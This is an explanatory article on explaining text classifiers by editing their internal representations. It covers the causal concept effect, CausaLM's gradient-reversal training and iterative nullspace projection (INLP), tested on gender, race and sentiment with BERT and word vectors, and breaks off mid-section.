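# Explaining text models by editing their representations: concept erasure and counterfactual representations

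## Why change the representation and not the text

Concept erasure and counterfactual representations are techniques for explaining how a model arrives at a prediction about a text. The model converts the text into a list of numbers, then computes its prediction from them. Researchers edit these numbers to remove information about a property of the text, such as the gender of the person it describes, or to change the value of that property. They then measure how much the prediction changes. Most of this work dates from 2020 or later. A more obvious alternative is to rewrite the text and run the model again.

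### A classifier of biographies

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web. They removed the first sentence of each, which states the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict one of twenty-eight occupations from the rest. In their invented example, the remaining text about a nurse, Nancy Lee, mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery. Recruiters could use a classifier like this to find candidates, so it matters whether the word "she" shifts the prediction from surgeon towards nurse.

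A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns the text into a vector, often with several hundred entries, called the representation. The head turns the representation into a probability for each occupation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, write the classifier as $\hat{y} = c(h(x))$, where $x$ is the text, $h$ the encoder and $c$ the head. In one of the biography classifiers, the encoder averages ready-made vectors for the words, and the head is a logistic regression. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and the model usually tested in this field, has a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the vectors from the layer below. One can cut such a model after any layer and treat everything above the cut as the head, so a text has as many representations as the model has layers.

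A concept is a property of a text that people can name and label, such as its topic, its sentiment or the gender of its subject. It seldom depends on only a few words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, a logistic regression given only the list of remaining words still predicted the subject's gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a neural network reached 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the most useful for the network's predictions. The logistic regression is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a representation.

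A successful probe shows that a representation contains the information, but not that the head uses it. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell pictures of horizontal bars from pictures of vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough examples, the network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar didn't change its prediction. An explanation method that relies on correlations still gave colour a score of 1.0, compared with zero when the colours were evenly spread across both kinds of bar.

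### The effect of a concept

The recolouring test is the model for a better definition. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect, or CaCE, as the average change in a model's output when someone sets a concept to a new value and leaves everything else alone. For a model $f$ and a concept $C$ that goes from value $c$ to value $c'$,

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)].$$

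The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over texts. The *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that a value is imposed rather than observed. Without it, the two terms would be the average predictions for biographies of men and for biographies of women. These groups differ in much besides gender; for example, more of the women are nurses. With the *do*, each term is the average prediction if someone had intervened in the process that produces biographies and made every subject a man, or every subject a woman, without disturbing the other causes of the text.

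The same idea applies to a single text. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CEBaB*, holds fixed the particular circumstances $u$ from which the text $x$ arose:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c'),\, U=u] - f(x).$$

In practice, we estimate a concept's individual effect as $f(x') - f(x)$, where the counterfactual $x'$ is the text $x$ as it would have been had the concept been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) treats the individual effect as the target for a local explanation, which concerns a single prediction, and the average effect as the target for a global one.

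Suppose the head gives a woman's biography probabilities of 0.7 for nurse, 0.2 for professor and 0.1 for surgeon, and gives the counterfactual biography of a man 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The ICaCE is the vector of differences, (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3). If the same change of gender moves a second biography by (+0.1, 0, −0.1), the average over the two is (−0.05, −0.05, +0.1). The shifts for surgeon, +0.3 and −0.1, partly cancel, so their average is a third of the first shift. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), the source of the first set of probabilities, adds up the absolute values of the differences to get a single number, which is 0.6 for the first biography.

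### Why the counterfactual text is hard to write

Everything in the estimate except $x'$ is easy to obtain. For the biographies, the simple approach is to drop the first name and swap "she" for "he". De-Arteaga and colleagues did this and found that the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the classifier. They also pointed out that the swap shows only what the classifier would predict if the biography had used the other set of gendered words, not what it would predict if the subject had been of the other gender. A man in the same profession might have trained elsewhere, specialised differently or described himself in other terms, and those details would have to change too.

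Even a purely grammatical edit to one word can require edits to others. In the Spanish sentence *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("the talented programmer wrote the code"), making the programmer a woman changes the noun, its article and its adjective, but not the second *el*, which belongs to *código*. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) automates such edits with an algorithm that follows the sentence's grammatical dependencies to find the words that must agree. The algorithm doesn't check meaning, so it also turns a sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies into one about a man who did.

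For most concepts, there are no rules for how to change them in a text. The running example in *CausaLM* is a CNN commentary on one of Donald Trump's State of the Union addresses. The commentator likens Trump to Ronald Reagan, calls his performance masterful but the man petty and vindictive, and recounts how he refused to shake hands with Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Suppose a classifier labels the sentiment of such articles, and someone wants to know whether the politician or the choice of adjectives drives the label. The politician influences the adjectives, as well as which other politicians appear and which events are worth reporting. If one replaces only "Trump" with the name of a Democratic senator, the article describes a senator delivering the State of the Union address and refusing to shake hands with a Speaker from the same party. Nobody would have written that article,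 so the classifier's response to it is weak evidence of how it treats real articles about that senator. Deleting the name does not help much either, since the rest of the article would probably still identify the politician.

Comparing existing articles doesn't isolate the effect of positive adjectives on a model's predictions, because articles with many of them tend to be about different politicians from articles with few. A difference in predictions could come from the adjectives or the politicians. Statisticians call this confounding, and the politician a confounder.

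Feder and colleagues considered two ways of producing the missing texts. Human editors could write them, but this would be too expensive for large datasets. Generative models could write them in principle, but in 2020, when this work began, the available models could not reliably change one concept while preserving the rest. Feder and colleagues judged the task "still intractable in most cases involving natural language".

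That judgement now looks outdated. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to change one concept while holding named confounders fixed, and the resulting texts gave strong estimates of concept effects. Their main complaint was the expense, and an alternative that looks up similar existing texts ran up to a thousand times faster. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, describe such rewriting as cheap, but they still check every rewritten text. They reject it if more than one or two other concepts have changed, and let the model try again up to five times. One of their examples shows why checking is worthwhile. To remove sensitivity to light from a patient's description, the rewrite replaces a headache "that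 gets worse in the light" with a headache "since this morning", which also adds a time of onset.

### Editing the representation

Feder and colleagues proposed an alternative that "manipulates the representation of the text rather than the text itself". It keeps the text $x$ but replaces the encoder's output $h(x)$ with an edited vector $\tilde{h}$, and uses $c(\tilde{h}) - c(h(x))$ instead of the difference between the outputs for two texts. They obtained $\tilde{h}$ by training a second encoder to forget the concept; later methods edit the vector directly. No one has to find words for a senator who might have given that speech, because the edit only has to alter the part of the vector that depends on the concept.

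Editing the representation avoids the need to rewrite the text, but it makes the edit harder to check. A person can read a rewritten biography and notice that the subject's university has changed, but nobody can check a vector by reading it. Amini and colleagues therefore warn that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to establish that an edit to a representation has changed only the intended property.

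Such an edit can either remove the concept, so that the vector no longer indicates whether the subject is a man or a woman, or change its value, so that the vector of a woman's biography resembles that of a man's. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, write the first as $do(Z=0)$ and the second as $do(Z=z')$, where $Z$ is the concept. They test sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", in which BERT must supply the verb. After the subject's number is removed, a probe should give singular and plural equal probability. After it is changed to plural, the probe should predict a plural subject, and BERT should give "open" a higher probability than "opens".

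Removing a concept and setting it to a chosen value can support different conclusions. Take a head whose score for "surgeon" is $s + 0.5g$, where $s$ summarises the person's experience and $g$ is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Changing $g$ from −1 to +1 raises a woman's score by 1. Removing gender, which sets $g$ to 0, raises her score by 0.5 and lowers a man's by 0.5. Over equal numbers of men and women, the average change after removal is zero, although the head uses gender. Feder and colleagues, who measure removal, avoid this cancellation by averaging the absolute changes across texts, but the result no longer shows who gains. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, prefer to set values for this reason. They argue that removal gives a concept's overall weight, whereas setting each value in turn shows which groups a classifier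 disadvantages. In the BERT experiments of Canby and colleagues, the methods that set values also made their intended edits more reliably than the two removal methods at every layer.

### Two questions

Researchers use edited representations to answer two easily confused questions. The first is what the model would predict for a different text, such as whether it would still predict "nurse" for a biography if its subject were a man. The second is whether the model uses information present at a given layer, such as whether BERT's layers above layer 6 rely on the gender information that layer 6 supplies. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues draw a related distinction between two causal chains. In one, concepts shape a text, and the text leads to a prediction. In the other, the model processes a text, forms its own representation of the concepts, and predicts from that representation.

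When the question is how a model would respond to a different text, the edited vector stands in for that text's encoding. Lemberger and Saillenfest therefore expect classifiers to respond to a good counterfactual representation as they would to the encoded counterfactual text. If a language model can write that text at an acceptable price, there is much less reason to edit the vector, though doing so remains useful for very large collections and for cases where the edited text would make no sense. When the question is what one layer contributes, editing the representation is the natural choice, because rewriting the input changes the representations at every layer and so cannot isolate that layer's contribution. Elazar and colleagues edited representations for this purpose when they asked whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words.

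Editing the text and editing the representation can give different answers even when both are done correctly. A counterfactual text can include the consequences of the change. If the subject of a biography becomes a man, a women's college may disappear from it, and that may change the classifier's output. An edit confined to the gender information in the vector would leave the college in place. Gat and colleagues explain that a text edit can let such consequences follow, which gives the total effect of the concept, or hold them fixed, which gives the direct effect. Editing a vector doesn't offer such a clear choice, because nobody knows in advance which consequences are encoded in the same directions as the concept.

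The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. If the model has finished using a piece of information before that layer, removing it there changes nothing, even though a different text would have changed the prediction. Later layers may also reconstruct what the edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words themselves visible to the model, probes on the later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below normal. After removals at higher layers, accuracy was 16.6 to 46.4 points below normal. Their method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so later layers can still use the information that remains. A small effect at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

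An edited vector may also be one that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) documents this for a wide range of editing methods. It gives synthetic examples in which the unnatural vector activates pathways that ordinary inputs do not, while the output is exactly what the experimenter expected. Such an edit could correctly predict the model's response to a different text and still mislead about how the model works. Comparing the edit's predictions with the model's responses to rewritten texts would not expose the error, because the two would agree. There is no equivalent standard for checking the mechanism because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason.

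## Training an encoder to forget a concept

CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, trains a new head on the altered vectors so that the head isn't applied to vectors unlike any in its training data. It starts with two copies of BERT, leaves one unchanged, and trains the other further until a classifier can no longer predict the concept from its output. Each copy then gets its own head, trained on the same labelled texts. The difference between the two heads' predictions is the estimate of the concept's effect.

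### Choosing what to forget and what to keep

The method needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The graph shows which concepts the researcher believes shape the text and how those concepts are related. The treated concept is the one whose effect the researcher wants to measure. The control concepts tend to occur with the treated concept, and the encoder should keep them. In the news example, the treated concept could be the adjectives and the control concept the politician.

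Without a control task, training an encoder to forget one concept may also make it forget correlated concepts. If articles about one politician contain more hostile adjectives, knowing the politician helps predict the adjectives, so training that makes the adjectives unpredictable also pushes the encoder to discard information about the politician. The estimated effect of the adjectives then includes any change in predictions caused by losing that information. A control task counteracts this by training the encoder to keep identifying the politician. But the politician's identity still allows a better-than-chance guess about the adjectives, so the two training goals conflict most when the concepts are strongly correlated.

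Some causal graphs make it impossible to isolate a concept's direct effect on the classifier. Feder and colleagues give the example of a doctor's notes, in which a patient's depression influences the treatment the doctor recommends. An encoder can't forget the depression and keep everything about the recommendation, because the recommendation partly reveals the depression. The estimate then combines the direct effect of depression with its effect through the recommendation.

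### Gradient reversal

BERT was trained to fill in hidden words and predict whether one sentence follows another. Feder and colleagues continue this training on their own data and add two small classifiers that read the encoder's output. One predicts the control concept, and the other, called the adversary, predicts the treated concept. Training adjusts the encoder to make the first classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

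For adjectives, they hide every adjective in a text along with an equal number of other words, and the adversary predicts which of the hidden words are adjectives. The control task is to label the parts of speech of the remaining words. For gender, the adversary predicts the gender of the person in a sentence, while the control classifier predicts the person's race. When race is the treated concept, the adversary predicts race and the control classifier predicts gender.

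Over $n$ texts, training adjusts the encoder to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\mathrm{mlm}}+\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\mathrm{nsp}}+\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\mathrm{cc}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\mathrm{tc}}\right).$$

Each $\mathcal{L}^i$ is a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The four losses are for predicting the hidden words (mlm), the next sentence (nsp), the control concept (cc) and the treated concept (tc). The treated-concept loss has a minus sign, so the total falls as the adversary's predictions get worse. The constant $\lambda$, which Feder and colleagues set to 1, sets the weight of this term.

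The adversary can't be trained with the same formula, because it would learn to give wrong answers and the encoder wouldn't have to remove any information. Training has to adjust the adversary to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tc}}$ and the encoder to raise it. Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), does both at once. They wanted to stop a network's internal features from revealing which of two datasets an example came from, so that a classifier trained on one dataset would also work on the other.

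The technique places an extra layer $R$ between the encoder and the adversary. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines the layer by two equations that no real function can satisfy together:

$$R(\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{v},\qquad \frac{dR}{d\mathbf{v}}=-\mathbf{I}.$$

The first equation means that the adversary receives the encoder's vector $\mathbf{v}$ unchanged. The second, in which $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, affects training, which uses the gradient to measure how much the loss would change with each number in the network. The gradient passes backwards through the adversary, updating its parameters as usual, and then through $R$, which flips its sign before it reaches the encoder. Feder and colleagues also multiply the gradient by $\lambda$. Suppose that a higher value in one entry of $\mathbf{v}$ would help the adversary. Ordinary training would change the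 encoder to raise that entry, but flipping the sign makes training lower it.

### The estimator

With $h$ and $c$ as before, write $\tilde{h}$ for the encoder that has forgotten the concept and $\tilde{c}$ for the head trained on it. Feder and colleagues call their estimate the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE. Over a set $I$ of test texts, they compute it as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TReATE}}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\left\lVert \tilde{c}(\tilde{h}(x_i))-c(h(x_i))\right\rVert_1 .$$

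The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all classes.

### Results on BERT

All the experiments used the smaller of the two 2018 BERT models, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Feder and colleagues tested four concepts and could produce counterfactual texts automatically for three of them. For those three, the true effect is the average distance, measured in the same way, between the original classifier's predictions for a text and for its counterfactual.

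To study adjectives, they collected 10,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films, half of them positive, and trained classifiers to predict the sentiment. The counterfactual is the review without its adjectives, so "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, and the classifier predicts the mood a sentence conveys, such as joy or fear. They changed the gender by replacing the name and pronouns (Sara becomes Dan), and the race by replacing only the name (Sara becomes Nia).

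Each dataset has a balanced version and two versions, "gentle" and "aggressive", in which the concept and label are artificially correlated. The gentle version of the reviews, for instance, omits the half of the negative reviews with the most adjectives. The aggressive version also omits the half of the positive reviews with the fewest adjectives.

Feder and colleagues compared CausaLM with two other estimates. One is the difference between the average predictions for texts with and without the concept. The other uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020) that removes a concept from finished vectors and has no control concepts.

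| Concept | Data | True effect | CausaLM | Group difference | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
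| | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.039 of the true effect. They also separate large effects from small ones, which the group difference does badly. Part of this contrast comes from the formulas, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the group difference but not in the true effect or TReATE.

An error of 0.03 is considerable when the true effect is small. In the balanced data, the estimate for race is more than three times the true effect. From the balanced to the gentle data, the true effect nearly doubles, but the estimate falls slightly. In six of the nine experiments, the confidence intervals for the estimate and the true effect don't overlap. Those intervals reflect only variation between texts, not variation from retraining the models.

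The results for gender and race are also harder to interpret than those for adjectives. Deleting adjectives from a text is similar to making an encoder forget them. The true effect of gender, however, is measured by swapping one gender for the other, while CausaLM compares a representation that includes gender with one that doesn't. Feder and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method can't switch a concept's value. Suppose the encoder forgets gender completely, so that its classifier gives the same output for the Sara sentence and the Dan sentence. The original classifier's two outputs can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from this shared output. Averaged over both sentences, TReATE must therefore be at least half the effect of the swap, but it could be much larger. The definitions don't guarantee the close match on gender and race, which is an empirical finding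 about these datasets.

The true effect of a topic can't be measured, because nobody can remove the topic of a review and leave a sensible text. Feder and colleagues instead used a statistical model to sort the vocabulary into 50 topics and checked whether the estimated effects were plausible. After the encoder forgot the topic most typical of films, the estimated effect in the balanced data was 0.207 on film reviews, 0.185 on DVD reviews and 0.147 on reviews of kitchen appliances. They found the order encouraging, but the kitchen figure is surprisingly high, given that the topic accounts for only 0.2% of the average kitchen review and about 28% of the average film review. Some of the effect could be real, since the encoder also forgets that the topic is absent, but it could equally come from other differences between the two classifiers.

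The evidence on control concepts is weaker. Without controls, INLP overestimated every effect, most severely for race in the balanced data, where it estimated 0.591 for a true effect of 0.014. Feder and colleagues suggest that the lack of controls may be the reason. But the INLP version also used a different classifier, a logistic regression on a single summary vector for each text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. A more direct test added a second control topic when training the encoder to forget the film topic. The estimate for film reviews fell from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced data and from 0.260 to 0.247 in the gentle data, and stayed at about 0.61 in the aggressive data. The two decreases are consistent with the second control removing some confounding, but they are small.

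### What a second classifier can show

CausaLM explains one classifier by training another. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) requires an explanation to reveal the causal role of a model's own representations. TReATE meets this requirement only if access to the concept is the sole difference between the two classifiers, but they could differ in several other ways.

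Separately trained classifiers disagree on some texts even when they have the same information, because training involves chance. TReATE adds up absolute differences, so these disagreements never cancel, and an encoder that had forgotten nothing would still score above zero. Further training on the reviews or mood sentences also changes the encoder, with or without an adversary. To measure this effect, Feder and colleagues trained a third copy of BERT on the same texts without an adversary. Their results tables don't give its distance from the original BERT, but Feder and colleagues report that using it in place of the original gave very similar estimates. The further training therefore probably didn't cause large errors. Chance differences still could have, since every experiment used the same random seed.

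The errors in the table fit this concern. CausaLM overestimated all four true effects below 0.12, as it would if chance disagreement added a few hundredths to every estimate. It underestimated all four above 0.3, so there must also be another source of error.

One possible explanation is compensation, where a new classification head replaces the forgotten concept with a correlated one. Suppose a classifier predicts "nurse" for every woman and "surgeon" for every man, in a collection where 90% of the women's biographies and 10% of the men's mention volunteering. If an encoder forgets gender but keeps volunteering as a control concept, a new head can learn to predict "nurse" whenever a biography mentions volunteering. The two classifiers then agree on 90% of the biographies, so the estimated effect of gender is small, even though changing only the subject's gender would always change the original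 classifier's prediction. The template sentences offer few such substitutes, because names and pronouns carry nearly all the information about gender. Good estimates on these sentences are therefore weak evidence that estimates will be good on ordinary biographies.

Control tasks can add to the problem because they train the encoder to make a control concept easy to predict rather than to preserve it unchanged. If the new encoder represents race more clearly than the original did, its head may rely on race more heavily, and TReATE will include that difference in the estimated effect of gender.

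A large TReATE therefore shows that the two classifiers behave differently, and the forgotten concept is a likely reason if the controls are good. A small TReATE could mean that the original classifier does not use the concept, or that the new classifier uses a substitute for it.

### What the adversary misses

The inference also depends on whether the encoder has actually forgotten the concept. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found that adversarial training may not make it do so. They trained encoders on tweets, either to predict whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative, or to detect whether it had mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained adversaries to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. The data were balanced, so guessing would be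 right half the time.

In every case the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, but the encoder's vectors still contained information about the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg showed this by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier, which they called an attacker, to predict the same attribute from the finished vectors. In the experiment on emojis and race, the adversary reached 49.0%, but an attacker of identical design reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones. For the encoder that detected mentions, the attacker predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, compared with 71.5% when the encoder was trained without an adversary. For gender and age, the adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

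An adversary's failure shows only that one classifier, at one moment in training, can't find the attribute. Suppose the adversary has learned that a positive value in some entry of the vector indicates a man. If training flips the sign of that entry, the adversary's answers will be wrong until it adapts, even though the vector is as informative as before. An attacker has an easier task because it learns from an encoder that no longer changes.

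Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, more heavily weighted ones and several at once, but no configuration removed an attribute completely, and none was best in every case. For emojis and race, five adversaries together lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but tripling the weight of a single one raised it to 60.2%. With ten adversaries, the encoder couldn't learn its main task at all. They concluded that one should never trust the adversary's score and should always train a separate attacker, preferably testing it on new data.

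Feder and colleagues ran such a check by training new classifiers on their altered encoders. These classifiers predicted gender and adjectives only slightly better than chance, but did somewhat better on race and topics. Any remaining information matters more in CausaLM than it would with a fixed head, because the new head can learn to use it. If it does, the estimated effect will be too small, which may help explain the underestimates for large effects.

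Adversarial training thus doesn't guarantee removal, and each new concept requires training another encoder. Lemberger and Saillenfest cite Elazar and Goldberg's finding when they contrast adversarial training with linear methods, which edit the vectors from a fixed encoder. INLP, for example, multiplies each vector by a matrix $P$ that removes the directions that linear classifiers use to predict the concept. Since the encoder stays the same, a researcher can keep the original head and compute $c(Ph(x))-c(h(x))$. Both predictions then come from the classifier under study, although the edited vectors may be unlike those its head was trained on.

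## Removing a concept by repeated projection (INLP)

INLP builds its matrix $P$ in rounds, training a new linear classifier in each. *Null It Out* introduced the method to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender and race, but the same matrix can also be used to test whether a model uses a concept.

### What one projection removes

A linear classifier for a concept with two values has a vector of weights $w$, one for each entry of the representation $x$. It multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$, then predicts one value if the score is above a threshold and the other if it is below. The nullspace of the classifier is the set of vectors whose score is zero. If the vectors have two entries, the nullspace is a line through the origin at right angles to $w$. For BERT's 768-entry vectors, it has 767 dimensions.

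Every vector is the sum of a part that points along $w$ and a part that lies in the nullspace. Only the first part affects the score. The following matrix deletes it:

$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w}.$$

Since $w \cdot Px = 0$ for every $x$, the classifier now gives the same answer for every text. If the concept has more than two values, the classifier has a row of weights for each one, and the projection removes every linear combination of these rows.

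The projected vector $Px$ is the point in the nullspace closest to $x$, so for a given classifier, projection is the smallest edit that sets every score to zero. It also limits distortion of the rest of the space, because the distance between two vectors shrinks by at most the difference between their components along $w$. Two biographies with the same gender score therefore stay the same distance apart.

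### Two rounds in two dimensions

Suppose that a representation has only two entries and that the concept divides the texts into two equally common groups. The second entry is pure noise with variance 1. The first is the sum of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the group, the same noise as in the second entry, and some further noise with variance 0.75. The group means are then (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and within each group the covariance matrix is

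$$\begin{pmatrix}1.75 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The groups differ on average only in the first entry, but the best linear classifier uses both entries. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the shared noise, which lowers the variance within each group from 1.75 to 0.75 and leaves the difference between the group means at 1. The classifier's weight vector therefore points along (1, −1).

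Projecting onto the nullspace of this classifier replaces both entries with their average, so the point (3, 1) moves to (2, 2). The group means move to (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25). The old classifier can no longer tell the groups apart, but their means still differ, so a new classifier can separate them using the sum of the entries. If the noise is normally distributed, the old classifier is right 71.8% of the time before the projection, and the new one is right 59.1% of the time after it.

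A second round removes the direction (1, 1), which moves every vector to (0, 0). No classifier can now recover the concept, but the projection has also erased the second entry, which on its own contained no information about the concept. Deleting only the first entry would have been enough, and one-step methods do this directly.

### The algorithm

INLP starts from the original vectors and repeats three steps:

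1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the current vectors.
2. Stop if it does no better than always guessing the most common value.
3. Otherwise, project the vectors onto the nullspace shared by all the classifiers trained so far, and return to the first step.

One round of projection is rarely enough because many directions in a large space partly predict the same concept. A classifier finds one good combination of these directions, and removing it leaves the others. Each new classifier has to find a combination independent of the earlier ones.

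The stopping rule is meant to achieve linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier beats guessing the most common value. As with an adversary, one classifier's failure doesn't prove that others would fail. In practice, the original INLP experiments fixed the number of rounds in advance, at 35 for word vectors and 300 for BERT. *Reason to Rote* (2025) instead stopped once accuracy fell below 0.1, which took at most three rounds.

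The simplest way to combine the rounds is to multiply their projection matrices, but the product isn't always a projection. It is one if the classifiers' weight vectors are at right angles to one another. *Null It Out* proves that they will be if the loss is convex and each classifier is trained by gradient descent from zero weights. Each training step then adds a multiple of an input vector to the weights. The inputs all lie in the nullspaces of the earlier classifiers, so the new weights do too.

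Rounding errors accumulate over hundreds of multiplications, however, and not every training procedure meets these conditions. INLP's inventors therefore used a formula by the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel:

$$N(w_1)\cap\dots\cap N(w_n)=N\big(P_{R(w_1)}+\dots+P_{R(w_n)}\big).$$

Here $N$ means nullspace, and $P_{R(w_i)}$ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along $w_i$. The formula holds because the sum on the right sends a vector to zero only if it has no component along any of the $w_i$. In each round, the program adds one more matrix to the sum and computes a new projection from the total, so the result is always a projection.

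### Hand-picked and learned directions

Before INLP, researchers chose by hand which directions to remove from word vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors computed from the contexts of words in Google News articles. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", but also to that between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

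To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference between the vectors in each pair. They used principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for most of the variation in these differences. They then subtracted the component along this direction from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition. They also adjusted the gendered pairs so that a neutral word such as "babysit" would be equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather".

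This edit removed less gender information than it seemed to. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words with the strongest male association in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female association. A clustering algorithm that was not given these labels split the edited vectors into two groups, which matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the edited vectors predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

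INLP's inventors also began with the difference between "he" and "she", but used it only to label words. They used the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, another set of ready-made word vectors. The 7,500 words furthest towards "he" formed the male class, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" the female class, and 7,500 near the middle a neutral class. They then ran INLP with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between classes.

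Before INLP, a linear classifier could tell male from female words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only information that linear classifiers can use.

To check whether INLP improved on the older method only because it removed more directions, the researchers removed ten directions with each method. Accuracy fell to 54.4% with ten learned directions but only to 80.7% with the differences between the ten hand-picked pairs. This is good evidence for learning the directions from data, since people can't list all the ways word vectors reflect gender.

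Other measures of gender association gave mixed results. After INLP, the clusters no longer matched the original gender associations at all, but words for professions kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original gender association and the share of its neighbours with the same association fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of this is expected, because "chemist" should stay close to other scientific words even if those words were originally associated with men.

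### Biographies

The second test used the 393,423 biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection that were still online. The researchers passed each biography through BERT, without training BERT any further, and fed the last layer's summary vector to a logistic regression that predicted one of 28 professions. They tested whether the classifier predicted each profession correctly as often for women as for men.

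A profession's true positive rate is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly. The gap is the rate for men minus the rate for women. The researchers combined the gaps for the 28 professions into one number by taking the square root of the average squared gap.

For this test they modified INLP by training the gender classifier in each round on biographies from a single profession, chosen at random. They did this because gender can be undetectable in the vectors across the whole collection but still detectable among the nurses, for example, and a gap within each profession depends on this kind of information. After 300 rounds they retrained the logistic regression on the projected vectors.

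With BERT, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With averaged word vectors, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.089 and accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470 for BERT. For word vectors it fell to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had reported 0.71 after deleting names and pronouns from the text, so editing the vectors removed more of the gender information than deleting those words did.

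The drop in accuracy has two possible causes. Gender helps to predict professions in this collection, so any method that removes it should lose some accuracy. INLP also removes one direction per round when a concept has two values, so 300 rounds can remove almost two fifths of BERT's 768 dimensions. Some of the information lost may have little to do with gender.

### Why INLP removes more than it needs to

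Each round of INLP makes the smallest edit that stops one classifier from detecting the concept, but together these edits can be much larger than necessary. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression.

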